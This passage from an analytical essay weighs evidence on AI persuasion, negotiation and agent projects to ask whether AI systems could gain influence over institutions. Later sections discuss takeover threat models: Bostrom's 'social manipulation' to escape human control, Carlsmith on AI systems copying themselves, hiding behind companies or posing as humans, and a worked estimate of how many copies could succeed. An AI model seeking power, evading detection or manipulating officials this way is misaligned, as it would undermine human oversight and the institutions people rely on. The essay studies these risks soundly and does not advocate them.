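Even this may exaggerate how much more persuasive larger models can become. Larger models were more persuasive mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers controlled for that, size no longer predicted persuasion. The leading models of 2024 already scored perfectly on coherence and staying on topic, yet their messages were not detectably more persuasive than those written by a model with 7 billion parameters or by human researchers. But the journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns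 for single-message political persuasion*, notes that a single message represents only some kinds of persuasion, such as a social media post, an advertisement or an email.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and rate their agreement with a statement before and after. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

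The researchers also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. One was post-training, the further training that turns a model trained on a mass of text into a useful assistant. Others were prompting, or giving the model written instructions, and personalisation, or giving it information about the person it is talking to.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
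| A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most, openly available models | 2.3 |
| The same method, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence instead of a prompt just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Picking the most promising reply raised the persuasive effect of a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and his co-authors conclude that near-future gains will come more from post-training and prompting than from model size.

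That does not mean training in persuasion matters more than general capability. The largest gain in the table came from undisclosed changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o, which may have improved the model at many things besides persuasion. Training aimed at persuasion alone helped the weaker models much more than the leading ones. Computing power is also only a rough measure of capability. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 probably took about five times as much computing power to train. The study is therefore better evidence that size is a poor guide to persuasiveness than that general capability is unimportant.

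The successful changes all made the models state more facts, or at least more claims that someone could check. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models that appealed to the listener's moral values, or drew out the listener's own experiences as some canvassers do, were less persuasive than models with no particular strategy. The models therefore succeeded more by having a lot of information than by cunning.

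However, prompting the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate to 62%, from 78% under other prompts. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that falsehood was not what persuaded people.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with people who are good at persuasion, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text with either a human or an AI system, without being told which. The AI systems were commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to argue with information.

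The researchers sought strong human competitors. They ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations each in their careers.

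After the first experiment, 43 debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, read its prompt, saw how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
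| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best workers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment. By that comparison, AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

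Debaters moved opinions only 3.6 points more than ordinary workers did, despite having years of training and a chance to win £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Speed explains much of this lead. AI systems answered within a second, with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote about 1,900 words and a coached debater fewer than 300. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI system that equals world-class debaters is still a very good persuader, but it does not seem to have arguments that they could not match.

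Hackenburg and colleagues again attribute the advantage to the number of checkable claims, which explained 89% of the differences in persuasion between their 13 experimental conditions. But the slowed AI made about 12 such claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made only about five, judging from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. If the number of claims were all that mattered, the slowed AI should still have won. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or made up for having fewer with something else.

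Some conditions favoured the AI. People couldn't paste in text, so they had to type every message during the conversation. The canvassers may also be better at talking than typing. And the conversations were all between strangers, whereas John Boehner's colleagues in Congress relied on lobbyists they had known for years.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

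The models in these experiments moved opinions by about 13 points on average, only slightly more than the 12 points for the newer GPT-4o in the 2025 study. The comparison is rough because the issues and prompts differed, but it does not suggest that models' persuasiveness has risen as steeply as their performance on many other tasks.

### Signing and giving

People may change their minds without acting on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and his co-authors therefore let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI increased it by about 21 pence. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later,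 neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

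The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only .05. In the second, the prompt telling the model to argue with information was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting signatures. A prompt that let the model combine all the other strategies produced the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already supported it.

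They infer that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is sensible, but 15 versions are too few to show that the two effects are unrelated. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.5 to .5. All eight prompts also raised signatures by 16 to 24 points, and any correlation is hard to detect when effects differ so little.

Whether an AI system is better at converting people or mobilising them matters a great deal to someone who wants to influence an institution. Gregory Watson mostly needed to mobilise legislators who already agreed with him, so a system good at that would have helped him more than one good at winning arguments with opponents.

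### Bargaining with the same model or the same instructions

Negotiation experiments with AI come closest to separating intelligence from strategic skill, because one held the model constant and another held people's instructions constant.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for a negotiating agent. Each agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the consistent differences between them came from the prompts.

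The best all-round agent had instructions to prepare before it started talking by working out its own goals, the value of each item, when to walk away and what the other side probably wanted. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value of its deals, the 93rd for its own share and the 97th for the other agents' ratings of the experience. A different agent, whose author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation, claimed the most value by tricking its opponents into revealing what they would accept, but their ratings placed it in the bottom 4%.

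Friendly AI agents reached more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more from each deal but did not reach more deals. This resembles what researchers have long advised human negotiators, although *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether AI bargaining results carry over to people.

A well-designed strategy therefore made a large difference when the model was held constant. But prompting a model to reason before acting also improves its performance on many other tasks, so part of the winner's advantage may count as intelligence. Strategic skill and intelligence overlap here much as they do in people.

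In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked 69 of its employees what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then traded for them in four parallel markets without consulting them on any deal. In two of the markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

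Employees with the stronger model completed about two more deals each. Items sold for about $20 on average, and the stronger model earned employees $2.68 more per item sold and saved them $2.45 per item bought. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Whether employees asked for aggressive or friendly bargaining made no reliable difference.

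Instructions probably decided who won the competition because the contestants had several days to test and refine elaborate plans. The employees only mentioned a preferred manner in an interview of less than ten minutes, and asking an agent to drive a hard bargain does not tell it how to do so. Together, the two experiments suggest that a more capable model bargains better when neither side has much of a plan, and that a good plan can make one copy of a model bargain much better than another. Neither experiment tested whether a weak model with a good plan can beat a strong model without one.

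The employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice a disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, while those with the stronger model rated theirs at 4.05. Among 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker one's, a split that chance could easily produce. The participants were volunteers at an AI company trading small items with colleagues, so buyers and sellers with more at stake might pay closer attention.

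A capable model is also of limited use to people who do not act on its advice. In an experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with help from a model that played the game better than humans do. The model's proposals created more value for the group than people's own. However, the model achieved less as an adviser or coach than as a delegate that could act for the player, because players changed, overrode or ignored its suggestions. Von Neumann also lacked authority as an adviser, but officials chose to believe him.

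People may also treat AI differently just because it is AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in which three players divide 12 points and any two can agree without the third. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. Others left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from their smaller shares in the agreements they joined.

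The label cannot have changed anyone's intelligence or bargaining skill, so the gap is purely an effect of standing. Godazgar and colleagues also told some groups that the AI was acting for a human, which made little difference to the gap. A person who sends a skilled AI agent to bargain may therefore lose some of the benefit of its skill if the agent is labelled as AI. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, nobody told participants whether they were talking to AI, so no label could have this effect.

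### Running a shop and pursuing open-ended goals

In all these experiments, someone else arranged the meeting and chose the AI's goal. Projects that leave AI agents to work for weeks are a better test of agency, but they have no control groups, and the organisers often change several things at once.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the shop lost money, and employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

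In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better tools, including customer-tracking software, and found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. It also opened shops in New York and London. Because the models and tools improved together, it is unclear from the profits which mattered more. The Decoder reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained.

The tungsten cubes are a case of influence in the opposite direction. The model had authority over prices, and customers with no authority changed them by talking to it. Most were probably doing it for fun, but the case shows that giving an AI agent authority can also give the people who deal with it a new way to influence decisions.

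The AI Village, run by a research group called AI Digest, gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared goal. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* explains that the agents can send emails, build websites and post on social media much as a person at a computer can. They worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents running for eight, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

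The agents had the goal of raising money for charity twice, and in 2025 they raised about $2,000. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that much more capable agents raised $510 in 2026. Most of the donations in 2025 came from people who were following the project, and who could at that time join the agents' chat to encourage and help them. By 2026 only agents could use the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. Tekofsky does not conclude that the newer models were worse at fundraising. Two fundraisers are weak evidence, but the difference suggests that an interested audience mattered more to the amount raised than a more capable model did.

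The newer agents built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which had no money to give. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. In the formula for repeated attempts, n (the number of attempts) was very large, but p (the chance that each would succeed) was close to zero. Watson also wrote many letters, but he sent them to legislators who could vote for his amendment.

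Agents in another project also had trouble getting their work in front of people. According to a language model's summary in AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025*, the agents made more than 52 exhibits but got only six onto the museum's public page. They spent much of their time on a website's permission settings.

It is unclear how much of this activity was the agents' own initiative. In 2026, after an assigned project, the organisers let the agents choose what to do for the rest of the week, but also urged them "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" (AI Digest, 2026). They had reason to, because GPT-4o, Tekofsky recalls, kept going to sleep in 2025. A year later, GPT-5.4 no longer did so, but it spent its time repeatedly searching the Village's history, which looked busy and achieved nothing. The models had become more persistent, but their choice of tasks had not improved as much.

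A later goal was to organise a real event in San Francisco. AI Digest gave four agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, an experienced human event organiser who would support their plans but could push back. The agents therefore started with a willing local ally, which most people trying to get something done have to find themselves.

### From a changed opinion to a changed decision

The people in the persuasion studies had already agreed to a conversation. Tomas, by contrast, got no answer when he first wrote to the management team about the purchasing rule, and a faster writer with more facts would have had the same problem.

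The Village's agents met such gatekeepers on ordinary websites. Reddit banned one of them in 2025. In 2026, another tried to post on two discussion sites, Hacker News and LessWrong, and had trouble because its writing did not look human. Hackenburg and colleagues expect websites and messaging services to tighten their identity checks as AI becomes more powerful. In their study of petitions, they suggest that AI may be limited more by its ability to get people's attention than by its ability to find the right way to persuade them.

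Institutions also rarely leave a decision to one person or make it straight after a conversation. Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority vote, and each member independently has a 30% chance of supporting a proposal. The proposal will pass about 10% of the time. The table shows what happens if an AI system can raise a member's chance of voting for it by 10 percentage points.

| Situation | Chance that the proposal passes |
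|---|---|
| No AI system | 10% |
| It persuades all nine members just before the vote | 27% |
| Only two members agree to talk to it | 13% |
| It talks to all nine, but the vote is ten months later | 12% |

The last row assumes that 14% of the effect survives, the share that remained when Hackenburg and his co-authors asked people for their opinions again. In Dahl's terms, the same persuasive ability gives an influence of .17 in the best case and .02 or .03 in the others. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much a ten-point shift in opinion changes an official's vote. Officials also usually know their subject, and AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

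Opponents would reduce the effect further. Nobody in these conversations argued the other side, but most lobbying campaigns face organised resistance from opponents who can use the same models. If both sides have equally good systems, the advantage may go to whoever has better access to the committee. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that companies which build the models could tilt such contests by deciding which positions their systems will argue for.

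However, the experiments may understate what AI could do in an institution. They usually allowed a single conversation with a stranger, whereas an official might consult the same AI assistant every day for years. The effect could then build up, or be renewed before each vote, although nobody has tested this. Even a temporary effect can matter when a decision takes effect at once. A signed contract remains valid after the signatory changes their mind, and the participants' donations were real even though the effect on their generosity had disappeared a few months later.

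Researchers could directly measure AI's influence on decisions. For example, they could give a random half of applicants for planning permission an AI system to prepare and argue their case, then compare how many permits the authority grants to each half. If they also varied the model and the strategy, they could find out which of the two changes more decisions.

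## What human evidence implies for the influence of AI systems

Many people who doubt that AI systems will gain much power over institutions argue from what we know about humans. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Among humans, measured intelligence explains little of the difference in influence.
2. Progress in AI mainly raises the same kind of intelligence.
3. Progress in AI will therefore add little to the influence of AI systems.

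The leadership studies support the claim about humans, since a correlation of .27 leaves about 93% of the differences in leadership unexplained. But those are differences between people, who all have a human brain and the same number of hours in a day. The conclusion also depends on how influence grows with intelligence above the human range, what else developers train AI systems to do, and whether a system that can run as thousands of copies is comparable to one person.

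### Authority and unpredictability

Patel argues that power mostly comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. He says Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government Trump heads as legitimate, not because Trump reasons better than everyone else. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people because they reward strategic reasoning and little else. In Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, every player starts with a country and armies, so the others have to deal with them, whereas a newcomer to a real negotiation may have nothing the others want.

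Patel also suggests that extreme power may be even less closely related to intelligence than to height. In the Swedish data on chief executives, however, heads of large firms stood out more in cognitive ability than in height. His main point still holds, because the evidence on autocrats and lobbyists also indicates that authority and access matter a great deal.

Barak and Edelman (2022) give a different reason for doubt. They distinguish work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a computer program or a bridge design, from long-term strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They expect AI to be far better than humans at the first but to have little advantage in strategy, because the distant future is too unpredictable for extra analysis to help much. They compare this with weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones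 for a few days ahead but lose their advantage over longer periods.

A standard formula for systems in which small errors keep growing shows why the returns diminish. If an error doubles every d months, a forecast stays useful for

T = d · log₂(E / e)

months, where e is the error at the start and E is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Suppose errors double every month and the starting error is 1/64 of the tolerable one. The forecast is then useful for six months. Information that is about a thousand times as accurate (1,024 times, to be exact) extends this to 16 months, so a huge improvement in analysis does not even triple the horizon. Politics does not follow this formula exactly, and Barak and Edelman do not claim that it is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

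However, people can pursue a distant goal without forecasting that far ahead. In 1982, Gregory Watson could not have predicted which states would ratify his amendment over the next ten years. He wrote to legislators, saw who responded and wrote to more. Someone who corrects course every month mostly needs to foresee the next month or two. Robert Moses also made the future more predictable by giving bondholders a legal claim that later politicians would find hard to remove. Unpredictability therefore reduces the value of elaborate plans much more than the value of persistence and quick adjustment, and an AI system could have both.

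Barak and Edelman point out that AI systems with long-term goals would not be competing with unaided humans. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with one run entirely by AI, and see no strong reason to expect the AI-run firm to win. Chess gives some reason for caution about this view. They report in a footnote that teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since the program AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Unlike chess, business has changing rules and unexpected outside events, so people may remain useful partners there for much longer.

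### Bostrom's superpowers

Barak and Edelman are partly responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI system take control of the world. Four of them are hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. The other two are closest to influence over institutions. They are "strategizing", used to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, and "social manipulation", used to win support, escape human control and get people to act as desired.

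Barak and Edelman answer that hacking, research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, not of leaders. They are also sceptical about social manipulation, and observe how little an advantage in intelligence can help a person talk a dog out of a bone. But people do get bones from dogs, usually by offering something tastier, which requires having something to trade as well as some understanding of dogs. To get something from an official, an AI system may likewise need to offer money, votes or useful information as well as better arguments.

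In *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system with that much strategic ability would overcome opposition almost by definition, so the claim is circular in the same way as the broad meaning of intelligence. Whether anyone could build such a system is a separate question. A system that outperforms every individual strategist would still fall far short of Bostrom's standard. Carlsmith similarly notes that AI systems could greatly outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human organisations, which will have AI of their own.

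### Beyond the human range

Intelligence explains only a small share of the differences in influence among humans, partly because humans differ little in intelligence. If everyone in a country were between 175 and 180 centimetres tall, height would explain almost nothing about who could reach a high shelf, but a person three metres tall could still reach it easily.

The formula for range restriction shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that test scores correlate .27 with influence among humans, and that a mixed population of humans and AI systems had scores spread five times as widely. If each extra point still brought the same average gain in influence, the correlation in the mixed population would be

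5 × .27 / √(1 + .27² × (5² − 1)) = .81

Intelligence would then explain about 66% of the variance in influence instead of 7%, even though the benefit of each point would be the same. The low share among humans is therefore compatible with AI systems gaining a great deal of influence from intelligence.

The human evidence is equally compatible with AI systems gaining very little influence from greater intelligence, because nobody knows whether each additional point would keep bringing the same benefit. The unpredictability that Barak and Edelman describe could make the benefit level off just above the human range. Comparisons between species do not settle this either. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that the much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us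 what an elephant is to a mouse, much larger but not in charge.

The benefit may also depend on the task. In the persuasion experiments, a tenfold increase in a model's size or training added only a few percentage points, which suggests diminishing returns in short conversations. The returns might be different for reading an entire legal code, which a human researcher would not have time to finish.

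### Training for agency and persuasion

Whether AI progress mainly raises test-measured intelligence depends on what developers choose to train. Patel says developers currently make models smarter by training them on specific valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. He concedes that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, so his argument depends on developers not training for them.

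Some AI developers have commercial reasons to build systems that plan and understand their situation. Carlsmith expects demand for such systems because many valuable tasks seem to require these abilities or benefit from them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also gives economic value as a reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals, and adds that training may produce such systems even if nobody intends it. She sets out these reasons to look for weaknesses in them. Carlsmith also notes, however, that translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require planning, and that firms may prefer specialised systems that do one job.

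The three properties that Carlsmith treats as prerequisites for dangerous power-seeking roughly match the qualities that help people influence institutions. Advanced capability covers intelligence and skills such as persuasion, agentic planning is close to agency, and strategic awareness is part of strategic skill. None of them includes authority or access. In his account, AI systems would still have to obtain money, computing power and human help, and he stresses that getting power is far from trivial for a system that seeks it.

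How easily developers can train a skill depends on how soon they can tell whether it worked. A conversation about a policy changes someone's opinion within ten minutes, and researchers can run thousands of such conversations. A constitutional campaign may produce a single result after ten years. Barak and Edelman describe a related problem with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that earn a reward shrinks exponentially:

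share rewarded = (1 − q)ᴴ

Here q is the chance of a dead end at each step and H is the number of steps. If q is 5%, about 60% of ten-step attempts succeed, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. As of 2022, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and similarly simple settings. That observation is now dated, but the formula still describes what a developer has to overcome.

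One solution is to reward intermediate steps, such as getting a reply to a letter or a meeting with an official. The system may then learn to collect replies and meetings that achieve nothing, much as some agents in the AI Village wrote thousands of comments for other agents. Developers could also simulate a parliament or a ministry, but the system will learn the wrong lessons if real officials react differently from the simulated ones.

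We should therefore expect AI systems to become good at finding rules and persuading strangers before they become good at running campaigns that last for years. But they could still learn agency. A short course made business owners in Togo more enterprising, and developers can change a model far more thoroughly than a trainer can change a person.

### Speed and copies

Carlsmith notes that computer clocks can run about ten million times as fast as neurons fire, although this does not mean that an AI system thinks ten million times as fast. AI systems are also easy to copy, whereas human campaigners cannot make a thousand copies of themselves with the same knowledge and aims.

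Speed helps only with the part of a campaign that the campaigner controls. Suppose a campaign takes one year of research and writing and nine years of waiting for committees, elections and court dates. An AI system that does the research and writing a thousand times as fast will still need nine years and about nine hours. Carlsmith recognises a similar limit for AI systems that try to improve their own abilities, because some of their trial and error may depend on slow feedback from the real world.

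Running many copies of an AI system can add more influence than running it faster, because the copies can wait for opportunities in many places at once. A thousand copies could follow a thousand city councils, read every agenda and submit a proposal whenever a suitable vote came up. Few human organisations could afford to do this. Watson had to choose which states to approach first, but the copies could approach all of them in a day and then concentrate on the ones that replied.

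### Groups and individuals

Patel uses research by the economist Garett Jones to argue that groups gain more from intelligence than individuals do. He reports that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. His explanation is that intelligence also benefits other people, since members of smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can build things no individual could. For example, Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire.

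The difference between the two correlations does not prove that intelligence benefits other people. Suppose countries differ in average test scores, and everything else affecting income is individual luck. This luck would average out across millions of people, so average income would follow average scores almost perfectly, even if nobody gained from living near intelligent people. A better test is whether one extra point is associated with a larger rise in income when we compare countries than when we compare people within a country. Even a larger rise between countries would not establish the cause, because rich countries can afford the schools and health care that raise test scores.

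Still, a large number of cooperating AI systems resembles a firm or a country more than a person, so correlations between individual scores and leadership may be the wrong evidence to use. One reader replied to Patel that humans need a leader partly because someone has to bring together different people's abilities. An AI system could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social understanding, and thousands of copies could pursue the same goal. Carlsmith adds that human organisations depend on human abilities and follow human values in important ways, and that an organisation of only AI systems would not.

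Identical copies of an AI system also lack a strength of good committees, whose members notice different things. The copies are likely to overlook the same flaw, and they may all produce well-written versions of the same bad idea.

Trevithick's life also shows that the people whose intelligence makes a group powerful may have little influence over what the group does. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and does not expect one AI to outthink everyone else. If such firms grew rich, their influence could belong to the AI systems that run them or to the human owners who give the systems their goals. We cannot tell which from evidence about intelligence, because it depends on whether the owners or the systems can overrule the other.

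### What an AI system cannot do alone

An AI system has no legal standing. It cannot sue, vote, hold public office or own a bank account in its own name, so it cannot directly use most of the ways of influencing institutions in the case histories. Watson wrote as a citizen, Schrems complained as a Facebook user whose data was at stake, and Moses signed documents as the head of an authority.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, uses the term "keyholder" power for power that comes from holding credentials others accept. A billionaire can move money because the bank accepts his password and signature, and a cleverer person without them cannot. The essay compares intelligence to a hacker's ability to gain permissions that nobody meant to grant. According to the essay, probably no individual human has ever made a drastic and rapid jump in power this way, because power mostly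 grows out of existing power. It nevertheless suggests that a system much more intelligent than everyone around it might be able to. It also suggests that world leaders find this hard to believe because their own power comes from holding keys.

An AI system without authority of its own depends on people, who may not carry out its plans. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus applies the military term "friction" to the ways other people spoil a good plan. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin had dictatorial authority and planned the invasion largely in secret, but informants, spies and officers passed on what they thought he wanted to hear. An AI system that relied on human accomplices could have the same problem, and even a more intelligent planner cannot easily correct for reports that everyone has reason to falsify.

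Institutions and their members also adapt. Elkus describes how Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to make the software that managed them raise prices. If an AI system found that a certain kind of letter persuaded town councils, other people would copy the letter, and councillors would stop reading it. The New Atlantis essay concedes that none of this decisively refutes the predictions of disaster. Human planners face friction too, and some succeed anyway.

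Carlsmith expects people to notice and stop many attempts by AI systems to gain power. In an easy case, a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In a hard case, the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He also expects institutions to have better defences by the time such systems exist, including AI that monitors other AI. A system that understands that it could be caught and stopped will be less likely to make attempts that would fail, so a lack of visible attempts would be weak evidence that it has no such aims.

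Secrecy is especially difficult for a system that wants to change a public decision. Someone who steals computing power can try to leave no trace, but getting a new law passed requires contacting the people who vote on it. The system could hide behind a company or pretend to be human, but it could not hide the proposal.

### How delegation changes this

People can supply much of what an AI system lacks, including legal standing and access to officials. Edward Blum also usually had no standing to sue, and he succeeded by finding plaintiffs who did. A company or campaign group could similarly file lawsuits that an AI system had identified, planned and written. A lobbyist could pass the system's memo to a senator who would not have opened a message from the system itself.

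Organisations can also give a system authority directly, as Anthropic did when it let Claude set prices in a shop. Barak and Edelman distinguish an AI adviser, which explains how each decision would improve something measurable, from an AI chief executive, whose long-term strategy people would have to follow without understanding. They think sensible company boards are unlikely to trust an AI chief executive blindly.

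That may be right about a single decision to hand over a company, but authority can also pass in small steps that each look reasonable. The firm in the purchasing example might first have an AI system recommend purchases for a manager to approve. If she accepted 990 of 1,000 recommendations in a year, the firm might let the system approve purchases under 500 euros on its own. It might raise the limit to 5,000 euros a year later, and then let the system choose suppliers. The system would then make most of the decisions the manager used to make, even though nobody had proposed putting an AI in charge.

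Competition can speed this up. Carlsmith points out that if incautious organisations use risky systems, cautious ones come under pressure to do the same. For example, a firm may feel unable to wait for three people to sign off on a purchase if its rivals approve theirs in a second.

The firm can take back authority from the system more easily than the state could from Moses, but this gets harder over time. Employees who understand purchasing may leave, and suppliers may connect their own systems to the AI. The firm might then keep the system even after losing trust in it.

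Having authority also doesn't necessarily give an AI system influence. The system may change few decisions if it follows a clear policy, but it will change more where the policy is vague, for example if it has to choose "reliable" suppliers and nobody has defined "reliable".

### An estimate in four steps

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these advantages and constraints combine. Suppose that an AI system tries to get a city to change a rule, and has to succeed at four steps in turn. It has a .4 chance of finding an institutional lever that could change the rule, a .1 chance of gaining access to someone who can use the lever, a .3 chance of persuading that person, and a .5 chance of carrying the change through the remaining votes and objections. Each figure assumes that the system has succeeded at the steps before. The chance of succeeding at all four is

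.4 × .1 × .3 × .5 = .006

or 6 in 1,000. The table shows what would happen if the system became perfect at one step and stayed the same at the others.

| Step made certain | Invented chance at present | Overall chance afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the lever | .4 | .015 | 2.5 times |
| Gaining access | .1 | .060 | 10 times |
| Persuading | .3 | .020 | 3.3 times |
| Carrying it through | .5 | .012 | 2 times |

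Perfect lever-finding, the step that depends most on reasoning, raises the overall chance only to .015. Better reasoning could not improve that step further, because a chance cannot exceed 1. Increasing access from .1 to .5 would instead raise the overall chance to .03, twice as high, without making the system any more capable. The weakest step has the most room for improvement, and for an AI system that nobody has invited, that step will often be access.

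Intelligence may still be important despite these numbers, because it may help at several steps. If a more capable system had a 50% better chance at each of the four steps, the overall chance would also rise to about .03. Because small advantages multiply across steps, a general ability could matter more than a study of any single step suggests.

Delegation has the largest effect. If the city lets the system decide on the rule, the system no longer needs to gain access or persuade anyone. The chance rises to .4 × .5 = .2, more than 30 times the original figure, even though the system's intelligence, agency and skill have not increased.

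Copies add repeated attempts. If 100 copies each try once, and each has an independent .006 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − .006)¹⁰⁰ = .45

If many copies of an AI system each tried an approach that almost always fails, and their attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success could be nearly half. But the attempts would not be independent. The copies share the same training, so if one misreads how city councils work, the others probably will too. They may also approach the same officials, or officials who talk to one another. A single decision, such as a rule that staff must discard messages from AI systems, could stop all of them.

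Suppose the access figure of .1 reflects such a rule, with one city in ten admitting AI systems freely and the other nine excluding them completely. If all 100 copies approach the same city, each still has a .1 × .06 = .006 chance of success. But all 100 fail in a city that excludes them, while in a city that admits them each has a .06 chance and at least one will almost certainly succeed. The chance that at least one copy succeeds is therefore about 10% instead of 45%, and a thousand copies would do no better.

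If the copies try one after another, each attempt can also change the chances of the next. Officials may become more suspicious, or the system may learn from its failures. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 11% if every failure makes the next attempt 5% less likely to succeed than the one before, and rises to about 85% if every failure makes the next attempt 2% more likely to succeed. How well the institution learns compared with the system may therefore matter more than how many copies there are.

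### What evaluators should measure separately

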